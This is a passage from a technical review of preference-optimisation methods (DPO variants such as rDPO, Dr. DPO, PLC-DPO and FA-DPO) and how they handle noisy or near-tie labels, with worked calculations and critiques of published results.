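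The experiment is weaker evidence about near ties than its motivation suggests, because $C$ is one number for the whole round, so a near tie and a clear pair get the same soft label. *CREAM* therefore makes training more cautious overall, as Anthropic's clamping did. Giving the ordinary DPO loss a smaller weight did not work as well, with a best second-round average of 81.32% for Llama-3, so the reversed term seems to matter. But the fixed mix also has a reversed term, and Wang and colleagues tuned it over several values, including 0.9, which is almost the same as *CREAM*'s 0.92 in the second round. *CREAM*'s 2-point advantage over the fixed mix must then come from the first round or from chance.

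One table gives the first round's consistency rate as 0.39 and another gives 0.73. At 0.39, the reversed term outweighs the forward one, and the loss is lowest when the policy slightly favours the response it ranked last. Wang and colleagues call 0.39 acceptable. If the first round used that rate, Llama-3 improved on all five tests while training mostly on reversed labels, and better labels can't explain the improvement.

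### Agreement between related models

The main objection to *CREAM* is that two related models can agree because they make the same mistake. The current model trained on labels from the previous one, and Wang and colleagues themselves expect the two to behave alike for this reason. Cautious training strengthens the effect, because a model that changes less in a round agrees more with its predecessor, and would agree completely if it learned nothing. Greater agreement then makes the next labels more confident.

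The measurements fit this objection. By the second round the consistency rate was 0.92, but the model's accuracy at ranking pairs never rose above about 70%. Suppose both models are right on 70% of pairs and agree on 92%. They are then both right on 66% and both wrong on 26%, so 28% of the labels they agree on are wrong, hardly better than the 30% for one model alone. With independent errors it would be 16%, but they would agree on only 58% of the pairs. A label of 92% also aims for a margin of 2.4, when an accuracy of 70% justifies 0.85. (The accuracy figures come from other pairs than the consistency rate, so this is only an illustration.)

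A more independent second ranker should then help, at least where the policy's own rankings are poor. Wang and colleagues tried this for one round, replacing the previous model with the outside reward model. Llama-2's average rose from 48.8% to 50.2%, while Llama-3's stayed at about 81.6%. Even unrelated judges are not fully independent. Lukassen and colleagues found that the typed decision models and ordinary AI judges from 2026 changed their verdicts on largely the same prompts, so a varied panel can still agree confidently on a wrong verdict.

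## The view that the training loss should correct wrong labels

Soft labels require an estimate of how uncertain each label is, which can come from repeated judge calls, checked pairs or a second model. Supporters of the third view accept that some labels name the wrong winner, but they leave the labels unchanged. They instead change the formula that turns each pair into a training step so that wrong labels do less damage. The developer keeps every pair, pays for no extra judging and can use an old dataset whose judge is no longer available. The extra computation is also negligible. In one timing test, 110 training steps took 377 seconds with *PLC-DPO* and 378 with ordinary DPO.

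A corrected loss requires an estimate of how often labels are wrong or which ones are wrong. Some developers assume one error rate for the whole dataset, and others estimate the chance that each pair's label is wrong, usually from the policy margin.

### Two losses for a single error rate

Suppose every label has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being reversed. In a 2023 note, Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed using the cDPO loss with the same soft label on every pair, a technique known as label smoothing. The loss is then $(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$, where $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ is the ordinary DPO loss on the recorded label and $\ell(-m)$ is the loss with the two responses swapped.

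*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) subtracts the swapped loss instead of adding it, and rescales the result. This loss is known as rDPO:

$$\ell_{\text{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The subtraction cancels the effect of random flips on average. Let $m$ be the margin in favour of the true winner. A correct label contributes $(1-\varepsilon)\ell(m)-\varepsilon\ell(-m)$ to the numerator, and a reversed one contributes $(1-\varepsilon)\ell(-m)-\varepsilon\ell(m)$. When these contributions are weighted by their probabilities, $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and added, the $\ell(-m)$ terms cancel and $(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)$ remains. Dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ gives the loss DPO would have on the correct labels, so statisticians call rDPO unbiased.

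rDPO and cDPO lead to very different margins. For pairs with a quality gap of 2 and 20% of labels flipped at random, ordinary DPO settles at a margin of about 1. With $\varepsilon$ set to 0.2, rDPO settles at 2, which matches the gap. cDPO settles at 0.56, because the flips have already moved the average label toward 50% and its smoothing moves it further. So cDPO makes training more cautious but doesn't undo the errors.

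On a pair with only one label, cDPO still limits the margin, but rDPO does not. The weight of each rDPO step is DPO's weight plus $\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$. This added term doesn't shrink as the margin grows, so memorizing labels, including wrong ones, lowers the loss without limit.

Near ties are the hardest case for rDPO. At an error rate of 45%, the loss is 5.5 times the forward loss minus 4.5 times the reversed loss. When the margin is zero, each label pushes with a weight of 5, ten times its weight in DPO, and 45% of the labels push the wrong way. The average push is 0.5, as with clean labels, but the standard deviation is about 5. The correction removes the bias caused by flips but adds no information, so it doesn't reduce the data needed to overcome random errors.

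rDPO's correction is meant for errors beyond the normal variation in labels between close responses. On pairs with a gap of 0.2, 45% of the labels should already favour the worse response under the Bradley-Terry model. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.45, rDPO would treat all of that disagreement as corruption and raise the margin without limit.

Some results reported for rDPO may not come from the unbiased loss. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the label-smoothed loss under that name, and *PLC-DPO* cites a paper on separating length from quality as the source of its rDPO baseline.

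### Weighting each label by the policy margin

A single error rate treats a near tie and an obvious win alike. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, propose a loss called Dr. DPO that needs no error rate. It multiplies the DPO gradient on each pair by

$$w=\frac{\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}}{\text{average of }\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\text{ over the data}}$$

where $\beta'$ is a setting with a default of 1. A pair gains weight if the policy already ranks it as labelled and loses weight if it doesn't. In the paper's example, one pair has a margin of about 2.3 and the other, whose label is wrong, about −0.5. Their weights are 2.0 and 0.0, but this is with $\beta'$ at 0.1. At the default they would be 1.4 and 0.6.

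The "Dr." in Dr. DPO stands for "distributionally robustifying", after a family of methods designed for the worst case, which give more weight to examples with a high loss. Dr. DPO's formula instead gives more weight to examples with a low loss.

At Dr. DPO's default setting, a pair's combined weight is proportional to $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$, which is highest at a margin of zero. A label that contradicts a policy margin of 2 gets 42% of that maximum, whereas ordinary DPO would give it 1.8 times the weight of a pair with zero margin. Dr. DPO therefore protects against labels that contradict a confident policy, but not against wrong labels on near ties, whose margins should be small.

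Dr. DPO also removes the balance that normally limits the margin. Its weight is the same at $m$ and $-m$, so correct and wrong labels on similar pairs have equal and opposite effects, and the margin keeps moving in the direction of the majority. With 55% correct labels, ordinary DPO stops raising the margin at 0.2, but Dr. DPO keeps raising it for as long as training lasts. This helps if the quality gap is wide and the minority labels are random flips. On near ties it exaggerates a small difference, and if judge bias produces the majority, it exaggerates the bias.

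Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues and reversed up to 40% of the labels at random. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that the policy's margins ranked correctly, and how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's response to the dataset's chosen one.

| Loss | Accuracy, no flips | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 40% flipped |
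|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| cDPO | 63.5 | 55.3 | 51.5 | 45.7 |
| rDPO | 64.4 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Dr. DPO had the highest accuracy at every level of noise, but flipping labels lowered its accuracy by 7.4 points, nearly as much as DPO's 8.4. Most of its lead existed before any labels were flipped. Wu and colleagues attribute that initial lead to errors already in the dataset, though the reweighting could also help for reasons unrelated to noise. The win rates are less credible, because Dr. DPO's rose by 5 points when 40% of the labels were wrong, which suggests that they vary considerably by chance.

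### Filtering and target margins

*ROPO* (2024) combines a loss that gives doubtful pairs smaller updates with repeated filtering of suspicious ones. To justify this method, the paper says that 10% more noise may lower DPO's win rate by 30%. That figure appears to come from the three-labeller experiment by Gao and colleagues, where it applied only to error rates above 40%.

Sun and colleagues' method, γ-PO, adjusts the margin each pair has to reach. Its loss is $-\log\sigma(m-\gamma_i)$, where $m$ is the policy margin and $\gamma_i$ is the target for pair $i$. The target is higher if the policy margin is already large and lower if it is small. The weight of a step is $\sigma(\gamma_i-m)$, so a lower target reduces the weight of a near tie only mildly. At a margin of zero, for example, lowering the target from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces the weight from 0.62 to 0.55.

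The γ-PO paper argues that its method amounts to label smoothing, applied more strongly to ambiguous pairs. The proof assumes the adjustment to the target is much smaller than the margin. That assumption fails when the margin is close to zero, where the argument matters most.

In the flip test, Sun and colleagues added γ-PO to SimPO, a relative of DPO that has a fixed target margin and no reference model. With Mistral-7B-Instruct and no flipped labels, the average score on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard was 26.9 for SimPO and 29.0 with γ-PO. With 20% of the labels flipped, the scores were 23.1 and 24.7. Adding γ-PO improved the score in both cases, but the score fell slightly more with it than without it, so the test doesn't show that γ-PO makes training more robust to wrong labels.

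### PLC-DPO step by step

*PLC-DPO*, from August 2026, can reverse a label or neutralize it as well as give it less weight. Each training step works as follows:

1. The procedure computes the policy margin $m$ for every pair in the batch, as DPO does anyway.
2. It standardizes the margin by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. The result, $z$, is positive if the policy agrees with the label more than it does on a typical pair.
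3. It scores three possible states of the label. A higher $z$ raises the score for "clean" and lowers the score for "flipped". The score for "tied" is highest at a $z$ of zero and falls in both directions. The scores become three weights, $q$, that add up to 1.
4. It mixes three losses with these weights:

$$\ell_{\text{PLC}}=q_{\text{clean}}\,\ell(m)+q_{\text{flip}}\,\ell(-m)+q_{\text{tie}}\log\big(1+e^{|m|}\big)$$

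5. It averages this loss with the ordinary DPO loss. The corrected loss counts for more when one state clearly dominates, up to a maximum of 85%. During the first 7% of training, only the DPO loss counts.

The first term raises the margin, the second lowers it and the third pulls it towards zero. The procedure treats the weights as fixed within each step, so the policy can't reduce its loss by changing how it classifies a pair.

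Standardizing can make a correctly labelled near tie look mislabelled. Suppose the running average and standard deviation are both 1. A correctly labelled near tie with a margin of 0.3 then has a $z$ of −0.7, because near ties should have below-average margins. If the three states start with equal weight, the default settings give "flipped" 81%, "tied" 12% and "clean" 6%, and at full strength the step trains against the correct label. With equal starting weights, "tied" can never dominate. At a $z$ of zero, the three weights are equal and the pair gets the ordinary DPO loss.

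### How PLC-DPO performed

The main comparison covers 57 combinations of training dataset, base model and benchmark. PLC-DPO had an average win rate of 60.5% against DPO trained on the same data (50% means no difference). The next best method, rDPO, had 55.5%.

| Training data | PLC-DPO's average win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 60.7% |
| HH-Golden | 74.3% |
| Nectar-60k | 50.6% |
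| ORPO-mix-40k | 50.2% |

The largest gain came on HH-Golden, where the chosen responses are much better than the rejected ones, so near ties can't explain the gain. On the last two datasets, which the paper describes as comparatively clean, PLC-DPO did about as well as DPO. It lost in 8 of the 57 combinations, all with Qwen2.5-7B on these two datasets. Most losses were small, but on MT-Bench after training on Nectar-60k its win rate was only 41.2%. With the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, PLC-DPO also lost to DPO on two of seven benchmarks after training on UltraFeedback.

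PLC-DPO's advantage grew when the experimenters flipped labels. With 30% flipped, its win rate against DPO trained on the same corrupted data was 72.3% on Nectar-60k and 69.5% on ORPO-mix-40k. Part of the increase comes from DPO getting worse. ROPO did almost as well on the corrupted data, with 69.3% and 68.7%, but it won only 25.9% on clean Nectar-60k, so a method that corrects too much can do more damage than the noise.

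The size of these win rates depends on the judge, which was a reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2. On the 80 questions of the Vicuna benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B trained with PLC-DPO had a win rate of 76.9% according to this reward model but 61.3% according to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Chance also matters on a benchmark this small. Over three training runs with different random seeds, PLC-DPO's Vicuna win rate had a standard deviation of 7 points.

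### Does PLC-DPO recognize ties?

In a more relevant test, the experimenters replaced up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs of equally scored responses and picked the winners at random. PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO rose from 58.3% with no added ties to 68.5% with 30% added ties. The win rate of RE-PO, which can reverse a label but has no tie state, rose from 46.8% to 51.6%.

The weights suggest that the tie state contributed little to this. A model trained on the original data gave "tied" an average weight of 0.094 on the added ties and 0.084 on other pairs. The gap was larger for "flipped", which averaged 0.194 on the added ties and 0.127 on other pairs. PLC-DPO therefore treated ties mostly as possible mistakes. This still reduces the push towards an arbitrary winner, because the forward and reversed losses partly cancel.

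The results on human disagreement are similar. MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 pairs with several human verdicts on each. The average weight on "tied" was 0.081 when annotators were unanimous, 0.090 when they disagreed and 0.100 when most of them called the pair a tie. These averages are in the right order, but the weight was low even for the pairs that most annotators called ties. In a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing the tie state lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flipped state lowered it to 51.6%.

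### Errors that depend on the pair

Most flip tests in this literature reverse every label with the same probability. But judges make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, so a single correction fits none of them well. In the earlier example, where half the pairs were clean and half were near ties, the average error rate was 22.5%. If a developer enters that rate in rDPO, the margins on the clean pairs grow without limit, even where the true gap is modest, and the margins on the near ties settle at 0.37, almost twice their true gap of 0.2.

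Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm* that whole preferences are not reversed in practice. They train on scores from 0 to 4 for each segment of a response. They model an error as a drop of up to 1 point in the chosen response's score and an equal rise in the rejected response's score. Such an error can reverse the order of two segments only if their scores are less than 2 points apart.

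Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip probability $\varepsilon_x$ for each pair. Their method, FA-DPO, trains the policy to predict the label as recorded, errors included:

$$\ell_{\text{FA}}=-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,\sigma(m)+\varepsilon_x\,\sigma(-m)\big]$$

The table gives the weight of a training step when the error rate is 45%. A negative weight lowers the margin.

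| Loss | Margin −2 | Margin 0 | Margin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| cDPO | 0.43 | 0.05 | −0.33 |
| rDPO | 5.38 | 5.00 | 4.62 |
| FA-DPO | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

FA-DPO barely trains on near-tie pairs, so its effect is much like filtering them out. The weight is zero when $\varepsilon_x$ is 0.5, and above 0.5 the training step goes against the label.

A small logistic model estimates $\varepsilon_x$ from the lengths of the responses, their probabilities under the policy and the policy margin. But labels alone can't distinguish a near-tie from a clear preference with corrupted labels. If 55% of the labels on some kind of pair favour one response, the responses may be nearly equal and the labels sound, or one response may be clearly better and 45% of the labels reversed. Xu and colleagues prove that the flip model converges quickly, but they assume that the policy already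 predicts the true preferences.

In the FA-DPO experiments, labels were reversed according to a rule based on features of the pair, and the policies were tested on clean pairs. With Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback and 40% of the labels reversed, accuracy was 51.9% for DPO, 53.9% for cDPO, 47.7% for rDPO and 70.8% for FA-DPO. Guessing gives 50%. With Llama-3.1-8B, FA-DPO's responses beat those of the starting model 68.5% of the time, compared with 56.1% for DPO.

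This is good evidence that a uniform correction fails when errors are concentrated in certain pairs, but it has little bearing on near ties. Xu and colleagues removed the pairs whose scores differed by 0.5 or less before reversing any labels, which cut the training set from 61,100 pairs to 42,400. The errors were also easy to predict, because the rule reversed every label whose flip probability passed a threshold. The logistic model used only length, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the true probabilities.

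FA-DPO also can't represent a judge that favours longer responses. Its features stay the same when the two responses swap places, so it can learn that labels are unreliable when lengths differ greatly, but not that the longer response wins too often. It assigns the same flip probability $\varepsilon_x$ whichever response is labelled better, although the label is more likely to be wrong when that response is the longer one.

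### When the policy confirms its own mistakes

Dr. DPO, ROPO, γ-PO and PLC-DPO all use the policy's probabilities to estimate which labels are reliable, and FA-DPO includes those probabilities among its features. This works if the policy has learned more from the correct labels than from the wrong ones. If it has learned a judge's bias, these methods will treat labels that reflect the bias as reliable.

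Suppose the policy has learned to favour longer responses by a margin of 1. The judge correctly prefers the shorter response in one pair, giving that label a margin of −1, and wrongly prefers the longer response in another, giving that label a margin of +1. Ordinary DPO gives the correct label a weight of 0.73 and the wrong one 0.27, which lets a minority of correct labels limit the bias. Dr. DPO gives both the same weight. PLC-DPO is likely to treat the correct label as flipped and the wrong one as clean.

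Repeated rounds make such a bias harder to detect. If each round uses the latest policy as its reference, the reference model already contains any bias from earlier rounds. The margins restart at zero and measure only what the policy has learned in the current round. PLC-DPO's warm-up with ordinary DPO gives the margins time to develop, but it also trains the policy on the biased labels before any correction begins.

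The paper on *PLC-DPO* acknowledges the risk of self-confirmation and reports several checks. With 20% of the labels reversed at random, the average weight on "flipped" was 0.473 for the reversed pairs and 0.197 for the others. A reversed pair had a higher weight than an untouched one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training left the 73% figure unchanged and raised the average win rate from 71.0% to 73.6%. Only 1.9% of the total correction occurred in the first fifth of training, so early mistakes had little opportunity to reinforce themselves.

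The results were less reassuring in another of the paper's tests, in which the experimenters reversed labels on what they call hard pairs. At low rates of corruption, the weight on "flipped" was worse than guessing at identifying the reversed labels. With 5% reversed, the weight averaged 0.074 on the reversed pairs and 0.275 on the rest, and "flipped" was the leading state for 26% of all pairs. It beat guessing only when 30% were reversed.

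The last check used 8,000 clean pairs and a separate reward model, which disagreed with the dataset's label on 22.9% of them. PLC-DPO tended to put more weight on "flipped" for these pairs, scoring 0.779 on the same detection scale, where 0.5 is guessing. This shows that the policy and a separate model tend to disagree with the same labels. But the reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2, which also scored the main results. If it shares a bias with the policy, both will treat some correct labels as wrong, and the final evaluation will count the mistaken corrections as improvements.

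## The view that close pairs teach the most late in training

Filtering, soft labels and corrected losses all reduce the influence of near ties. Some researchers argue that late in training, a developer should instead look for close pairs and train on more of them. They reason that a label carries the most information when the outcome is uncertain, and that a capable policy has little left to learn from pairs with an obvious winner.

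### The information in one label

Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one label on a pair with quality gap $d$ carries this much information about the gap:

$$I(d)=p(1-p),\qquad p=\sigma(d)$$

The formula comes from the curvature of the label's log-probability, which is $-p(1-p)$ whichever response wins. The information is 0.25 at an exact tie, about 0.25 at a gap of 0.2, 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.018 at a gap of 4. When the better response almost always wins, one more win is weak evidence about whether the gap is 4 or 6.

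This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which one label at a gap of 2 was worth about 58 at a gap of 0.2. That calculation measured how well labels identify the better response, while Fisher information measures how precisely they estimate the size of the gap. After $n$ labels, the standard error of the estimated gap is $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. Getting it down to half the gap takes about 10 labels for a gap of 2 and about 400 for a gap of 0.2. Each label on the near tie gives more information about the size of the gap, but showing which response is better requires a much more precise estimate.

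Labels on close pairs are therefore an expensive way to find the winners of those pairs. They can still be worthwhile if they help a model judge other pairs. Suppose a reward model scores responses by adding up weighted features, such as accuracy and clarity, and let the vector $z$ be the difference between two responses' features. A label's information about the weights is then

$$p(1-p)\,zz^\top$$

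so it also depends on how much the responses differ. For two paraphrases, $z$ is close to zero and the label adds almost nothing. If one response is more accurate, the other is clearer and the two advantages cancel, $z$ is large and the label helps show how much accuracy is worth relative to clarity. If the responses differ in only one feature, the gap can be small only when that difference is small, and the most informative gap is about 2.4. The statistical argument therefore favours pairs with large differences that nearly cancel, not near ties in general.

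### Choosing which pairs to label

Active preference learning chooses which pairs to label to get the most from a limited labelling budget. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) aim to identify the better response in every pair with as few labels as possible. They start from the idea that pairs with small reward differences are the most ambiguous and so the most worth labelling.

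Their simpler method estimates the gap $\hat d$ for every pair, along with a confidence interval that extends a distance $D$ on either side. It then asks for a label on the pair with the highest value of

$$D-|\hat d|$$

A pair with an estimated gap of 1.5 and a $D$ of 1 scores −0.5. Its whole interval is above zero, so the winner is already clear. A pair with an estimated gap of 0.1 and a $D$ of 0.4 scores 0.3, so it is chosen before the first pair. Methods that consider only the width of the interval would choose the first pair instead.

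Zhao and Jun prove that the difference can be large. In their example, $k$ pairs have nothing in common, one has a small gap $\epsilon$ and the rest have a gap of 1. A method based only on width needs roughly $k/\epsilon^2$ labels, while theirs needs roughly $k+1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, that is 10,000 against 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Their method needs fewer labels in total because it requests fewer for the clear pairs. The close pair still needs $1/\epsilon^2$ labels, and an exact tie would have no winner to find, however many labels were collected. Zhao and Jun exclude exact ties by assuming that every gap is nonzero.

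Zhao and Jun tested their method on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, training only a linear scoring layer on top of a small, frozen Gemma 2 model. They chose 50 pairs at a time and averaged the results over 50 runs. Their method ranked held-out pairs more accurately than five alternatives, including random choice. Uncertainty sampling, which always picks the pairs with the smallest estimated gap, lagged at first but eventually did about as well. The trained scorers then chose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models graded the choices. The new method again did best, although some confidence intervals included zero.

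A simulation in the same paper shows the danger of choosing only close pairs. It had 60 pairs with clear gaps and 40 close pairs that all differed along the same direction. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on the close pairs, left many of the clear ones unsettled and did significantly worse than every other method, including random choice. However, the setup put near ties at a disadvantage. The close pairs were more like paraphrases than trade-offs, with feature differences only 0.15 times as long as in the clear pairs, so each label on a close pair carried only about 2% as much information about the weights.

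Only some active selection rules choose close pairs. *CoAct* (2026) describes a rule from Muldrew and colleagues (2024) that picks the pairs whose winner the model is least certain about. *Random Is Hard to Beat* cites the same work but tests a rule that first picks the prompts with the most uncertain responses and then the pairs with the largest policy margin in either direction. This rule gave no consistent improvement over random pairs, even with labels from OpenAI's GPT-5 models, and each cycle of selection and training took 20 times as long. The experiment did not test selecting near ties.

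In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) use two methods that favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. They report matching or beating standard datasets with as little as a sixth of the labels. Both methods also did better than a rule that picks the pair with the most uncertain outcome. But the responses came from 30 different models, and wide gaps are far easier to find among those than among samples from one late-stage policy.

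### Harder pairs for a better policy

If a policy gives an obviously bad response once in 10,000 samples, making such responses even rarer changes almost nothing for users, so any remaining improvement has to come from choosing better among plausible responses. This is a better practical argument for close pairs than the small weight DPO gives to pairs the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin, because margins restart at zero whenever the latest policy becomes the reference model.

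Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Just Say What You Want*, built a training schedule around this idea. They had found that Mistral-7B was a poor judge of its own responses, giving about 80% of them a score of 4 out of 5, so they did without a judge. Each of their three rounds works as follows:

1. The policy writes the chosen response after an instruction to produce one that deserves 10 out of 10.
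2. It writes the rejected response after an instruction to produce one that deserves a lower score. This score is 3 in the first round, 5 in the second and 7 in the third.
3. A relative of DPO trains the policy on these pairs, without the added instructions, and the result becomes the reference model for the next round.

Ratings from a separate reward model showed that higher requested scores produced better responses on average, and that the chosen and rejected responses became closer in quality from round to round.

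The table compares this schedule with two alternatives, using the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 for Mistral-7B.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected score rises from 3 to 5 to 7 | 23.4% | 24.2% | 25.9% |
| Rejected score stays at 3 | 23.4% | 22.8% | 23.7% |
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 19.9% | 20.8% | 19.7% |

The narrowing schedule finished 2.2 points above the fixed one. On MT-Bench it scored only slightly higher, 6.0 against 5.9. Xu and colleagues report no repeat runs, so chance may explain part of the gain.

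The schedule also changed the kind of mistakes in the weaker responses, as well as the size of the gap. A policy told to write a 3-out-of-10 response will make mistakes it would rarely make otherwise, while a 7-out-of-10 response is closer to its normal output. Training against realistic mistakes may have helped more than training on closer pairs. The requested scores of 7 and 10 are also some way from a tie. Because the instructions determined the labels, the experiment can't show whether an AI judge's verdicts on near ties are worth training on.

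### Selection by another model's DPO margin

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, select pairs from existing datasets. Their "implicit reward gap" has the same formula as the policy margin, but they calculate it with a different model, a Llama 3 model that has already been through preference training. The reference is the version of that model from before preference training. They calculate the gap for every pair and train another model on the 10% with the smallest gaps.

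Because the gap keeps its sign, the lowest gaps can be far from zero. A pair at −6 comes before a pair at 0.1, and the pairs at the top of the list are those in which the selector scores the rejected response furthest above the chosen one. If more than 10% of a dataset has a negative gap, the selector's scores conflict with the label on every selected pair. The paper's mathematical justification covers only gaps of zero or more, where the DPO weight is highest at zero. Dr. DPO and PLC-DPO treat the same kind of conflict, measured with the policy being trained, as a reason to distrust the label.

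A gap close to zero doesn't always mean that two responses are nearly tied in quality. If a selector lacks the ferry timetable, its gap may be close to zero for a pair where one answer says 17:40 and the other says 18:40, although a correct label there would be very useful. The gap may be just as small between a short correct answer and a chattier one, where there is nothing to learn about quality.

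The table shows the accuracy of reward models on RewardBench and the length-adjusted win rate of policies trained with DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, both in percent.

| Dataset | RewardBench, selected 10% | RewardBench, random 10% | RewardBench, all pairs | AlpacaEval, selected 10% | AlpacaEval, random 10% | AlpacaEval, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
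| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

Training on the selected pairs beat training on a random tenth of the data every time. Compared with training on the full data, it worked at least about as well for DPO but slightly worse for most of the reward models. Qi and colleagues write that their reward models beat those trained on the full data in more than 67.5% of cases, but their table of overall and category scores shows 11 wins out of 20.

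Two other results suggest that many of the contradicted labels were wrong. On RewardBench's reasoning category, training on the selected pairs gave lower accuracy than training on random ones for three of the four datasets. With the Skywork data, accuracy was 61.4% for the selected pairs, 63.4% for random ones and 83.5% for the full data. On SHP, training on the lowest 5% gave an overall accuracy of 62.8%, compared with 70.6% for the lowest 10%. A shortage of data probably doesn't explain the drop, since 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, more than the selected 10% of any other dataset. The pairs with the most negative gaps were probably the least useful.

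### What the labels must be like

The information formula assumes the judge's errors follow the Bradley-Terry model. If a judge adds $b$ to the score of the longer response, it picks that response with probability $\sigma(d+b)$, where $d$ is now the longer response's true lead. Its labels then reflect quality plus bias. If $b = 1$, its verdicts are most uncertain when the shorter response is better by 1, so a method that selects pairs with uncertain verdicts will choose those pairs instead of true ties.

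Making the judge more consistent doesn't solve this. If a judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair, active selection can work even faster. In the simplest case, each well-chosen question halves the range where the judge's dividing line between two kinds of response could lie. But the line it finds still reflects the judge's bias.

A judge with poor perception also removes most of the advantage of near ties. If it picks the better response with probability $\sigma(d/3)$, the information in a label is 0.028 at a tie and 0.025 at a gap of 2. The label on the tie is then a ninth as informative as before, and only 12% more informative than the label on the clear pair.

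Training on close pairs therefore requires better labels than a single verdict from an ordinary judge. A stronger judge can provide them if it detects differences that the first one misses and doesn't share its biases. Repeated labels help only if their errors are independent and unbiased. Even then, about 400 labels is a lot to collect to find a response that is better by 0.2.

This view is strongest for tasks with checkable answers. Two solutions to a mathematics problem may be almost identical, and the policy may be equally likely to write either, but an answer key shows which one is right. These pairs are hard for the policy and have a wide quality gap, so the policy can learn a lot from a correct label. The case for training on pairs of nearly equal quality is much weaker.

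## The view that the choice of pairs is what needs fixing

Whether a pair is a near tie depends on which two responses are compared, so supporters of the fifth view want to change how responses are sampled and paired before anyone softens labels or corrects the loss. The same policy, given the same prompt, can produce two responses that are close in quality or far apart, and a developer can also take one of the responses from another model. If the quality gap is wide enough, even a mediocre judge will pick the better response, and ordinary DPO works as intended. Better sampling could produce more of these widely separated pairs, while margin filtering can only keep the ones that sampling happens to produce, which may be very few late in training.

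### Best-versus-worst pairing

The usual way to get a wide gap is to pair the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of $N$ responses to a prompt. This method is weak because it selects on the judge's scores, including their errors. The highest-scoring response is probably good but probably also overrated, and the lowest-scoring one is probably underrated, so the judged gap is wider than the true gap.

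Suppose that true quality varies between responses with a standard deviation of $s$, that the judge adds random errors with a standard deviation of $v$, and that both are normally distributed. Then on average

$$\text{judged gap}=R_N\sqrt{s^2+v^2},\qquad \text{true gap}=R_N\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+v^2}}$$

where $R_N$ is the average distance between the highest and lowest of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 16 draws it is about 3.5. The table shows what happens with 16 samples and a $v$ of 1 when the responses become more alike.

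| Standard deviation of true quality | Judged gap | True gap | Wrong labels, best versus worst | Wrong labels, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 27% | 42% |

Best-versus-worst pairing still beats random pairing in the second row. But the true gap has fallen by more than 90% and the judged gap by only 27%, so a filter that requires a margin of 2 would keep almost every pair. More samples hardly help, since using 64 raises the judged gap to 4.8 but the true gap only to 0.3.

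In the second row, 3.4 points of the judged gap are judge error, about three times as much as in a random pair. If that error comes from the judge preferring longer responses, the chosen response will usually be among the longest of the 16 and the rejected response among the shortest, so the policy mainly learns to write longer responses.

A developer might be able to use the scores to detect that the responses have converged, and then stop sampling. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar rule. After three responses to a prompt, it estimates the average and spread of their scores, and it continues only while the expected improvement in the best score justifies generating another response. The rule stops early when scores vary little, and it cut the average number of samples by up to 80% with little loss of quality. But the spread it estimates includes the judge's errors.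 In the example, that spread falls only from 1.4 to 1.0 while the spread of true quality falls to a quarter of its earlier value, so the rule could keep drawing samples whose scores differ mostly because of judge error.

### When more samples make the policy worse

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that training on the best and worst responses to each prompt can become less effective as the number of sampled responses grows. They sampled responses to the UltraFeedback prompts from four Llama-3 and Mistral models, scored them with the reward model ArmoRM, and trained each model with DPO on its own best and worst responses. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. The other three models, tested with up to 200 samples per prompt, didn't improve steadily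 either.

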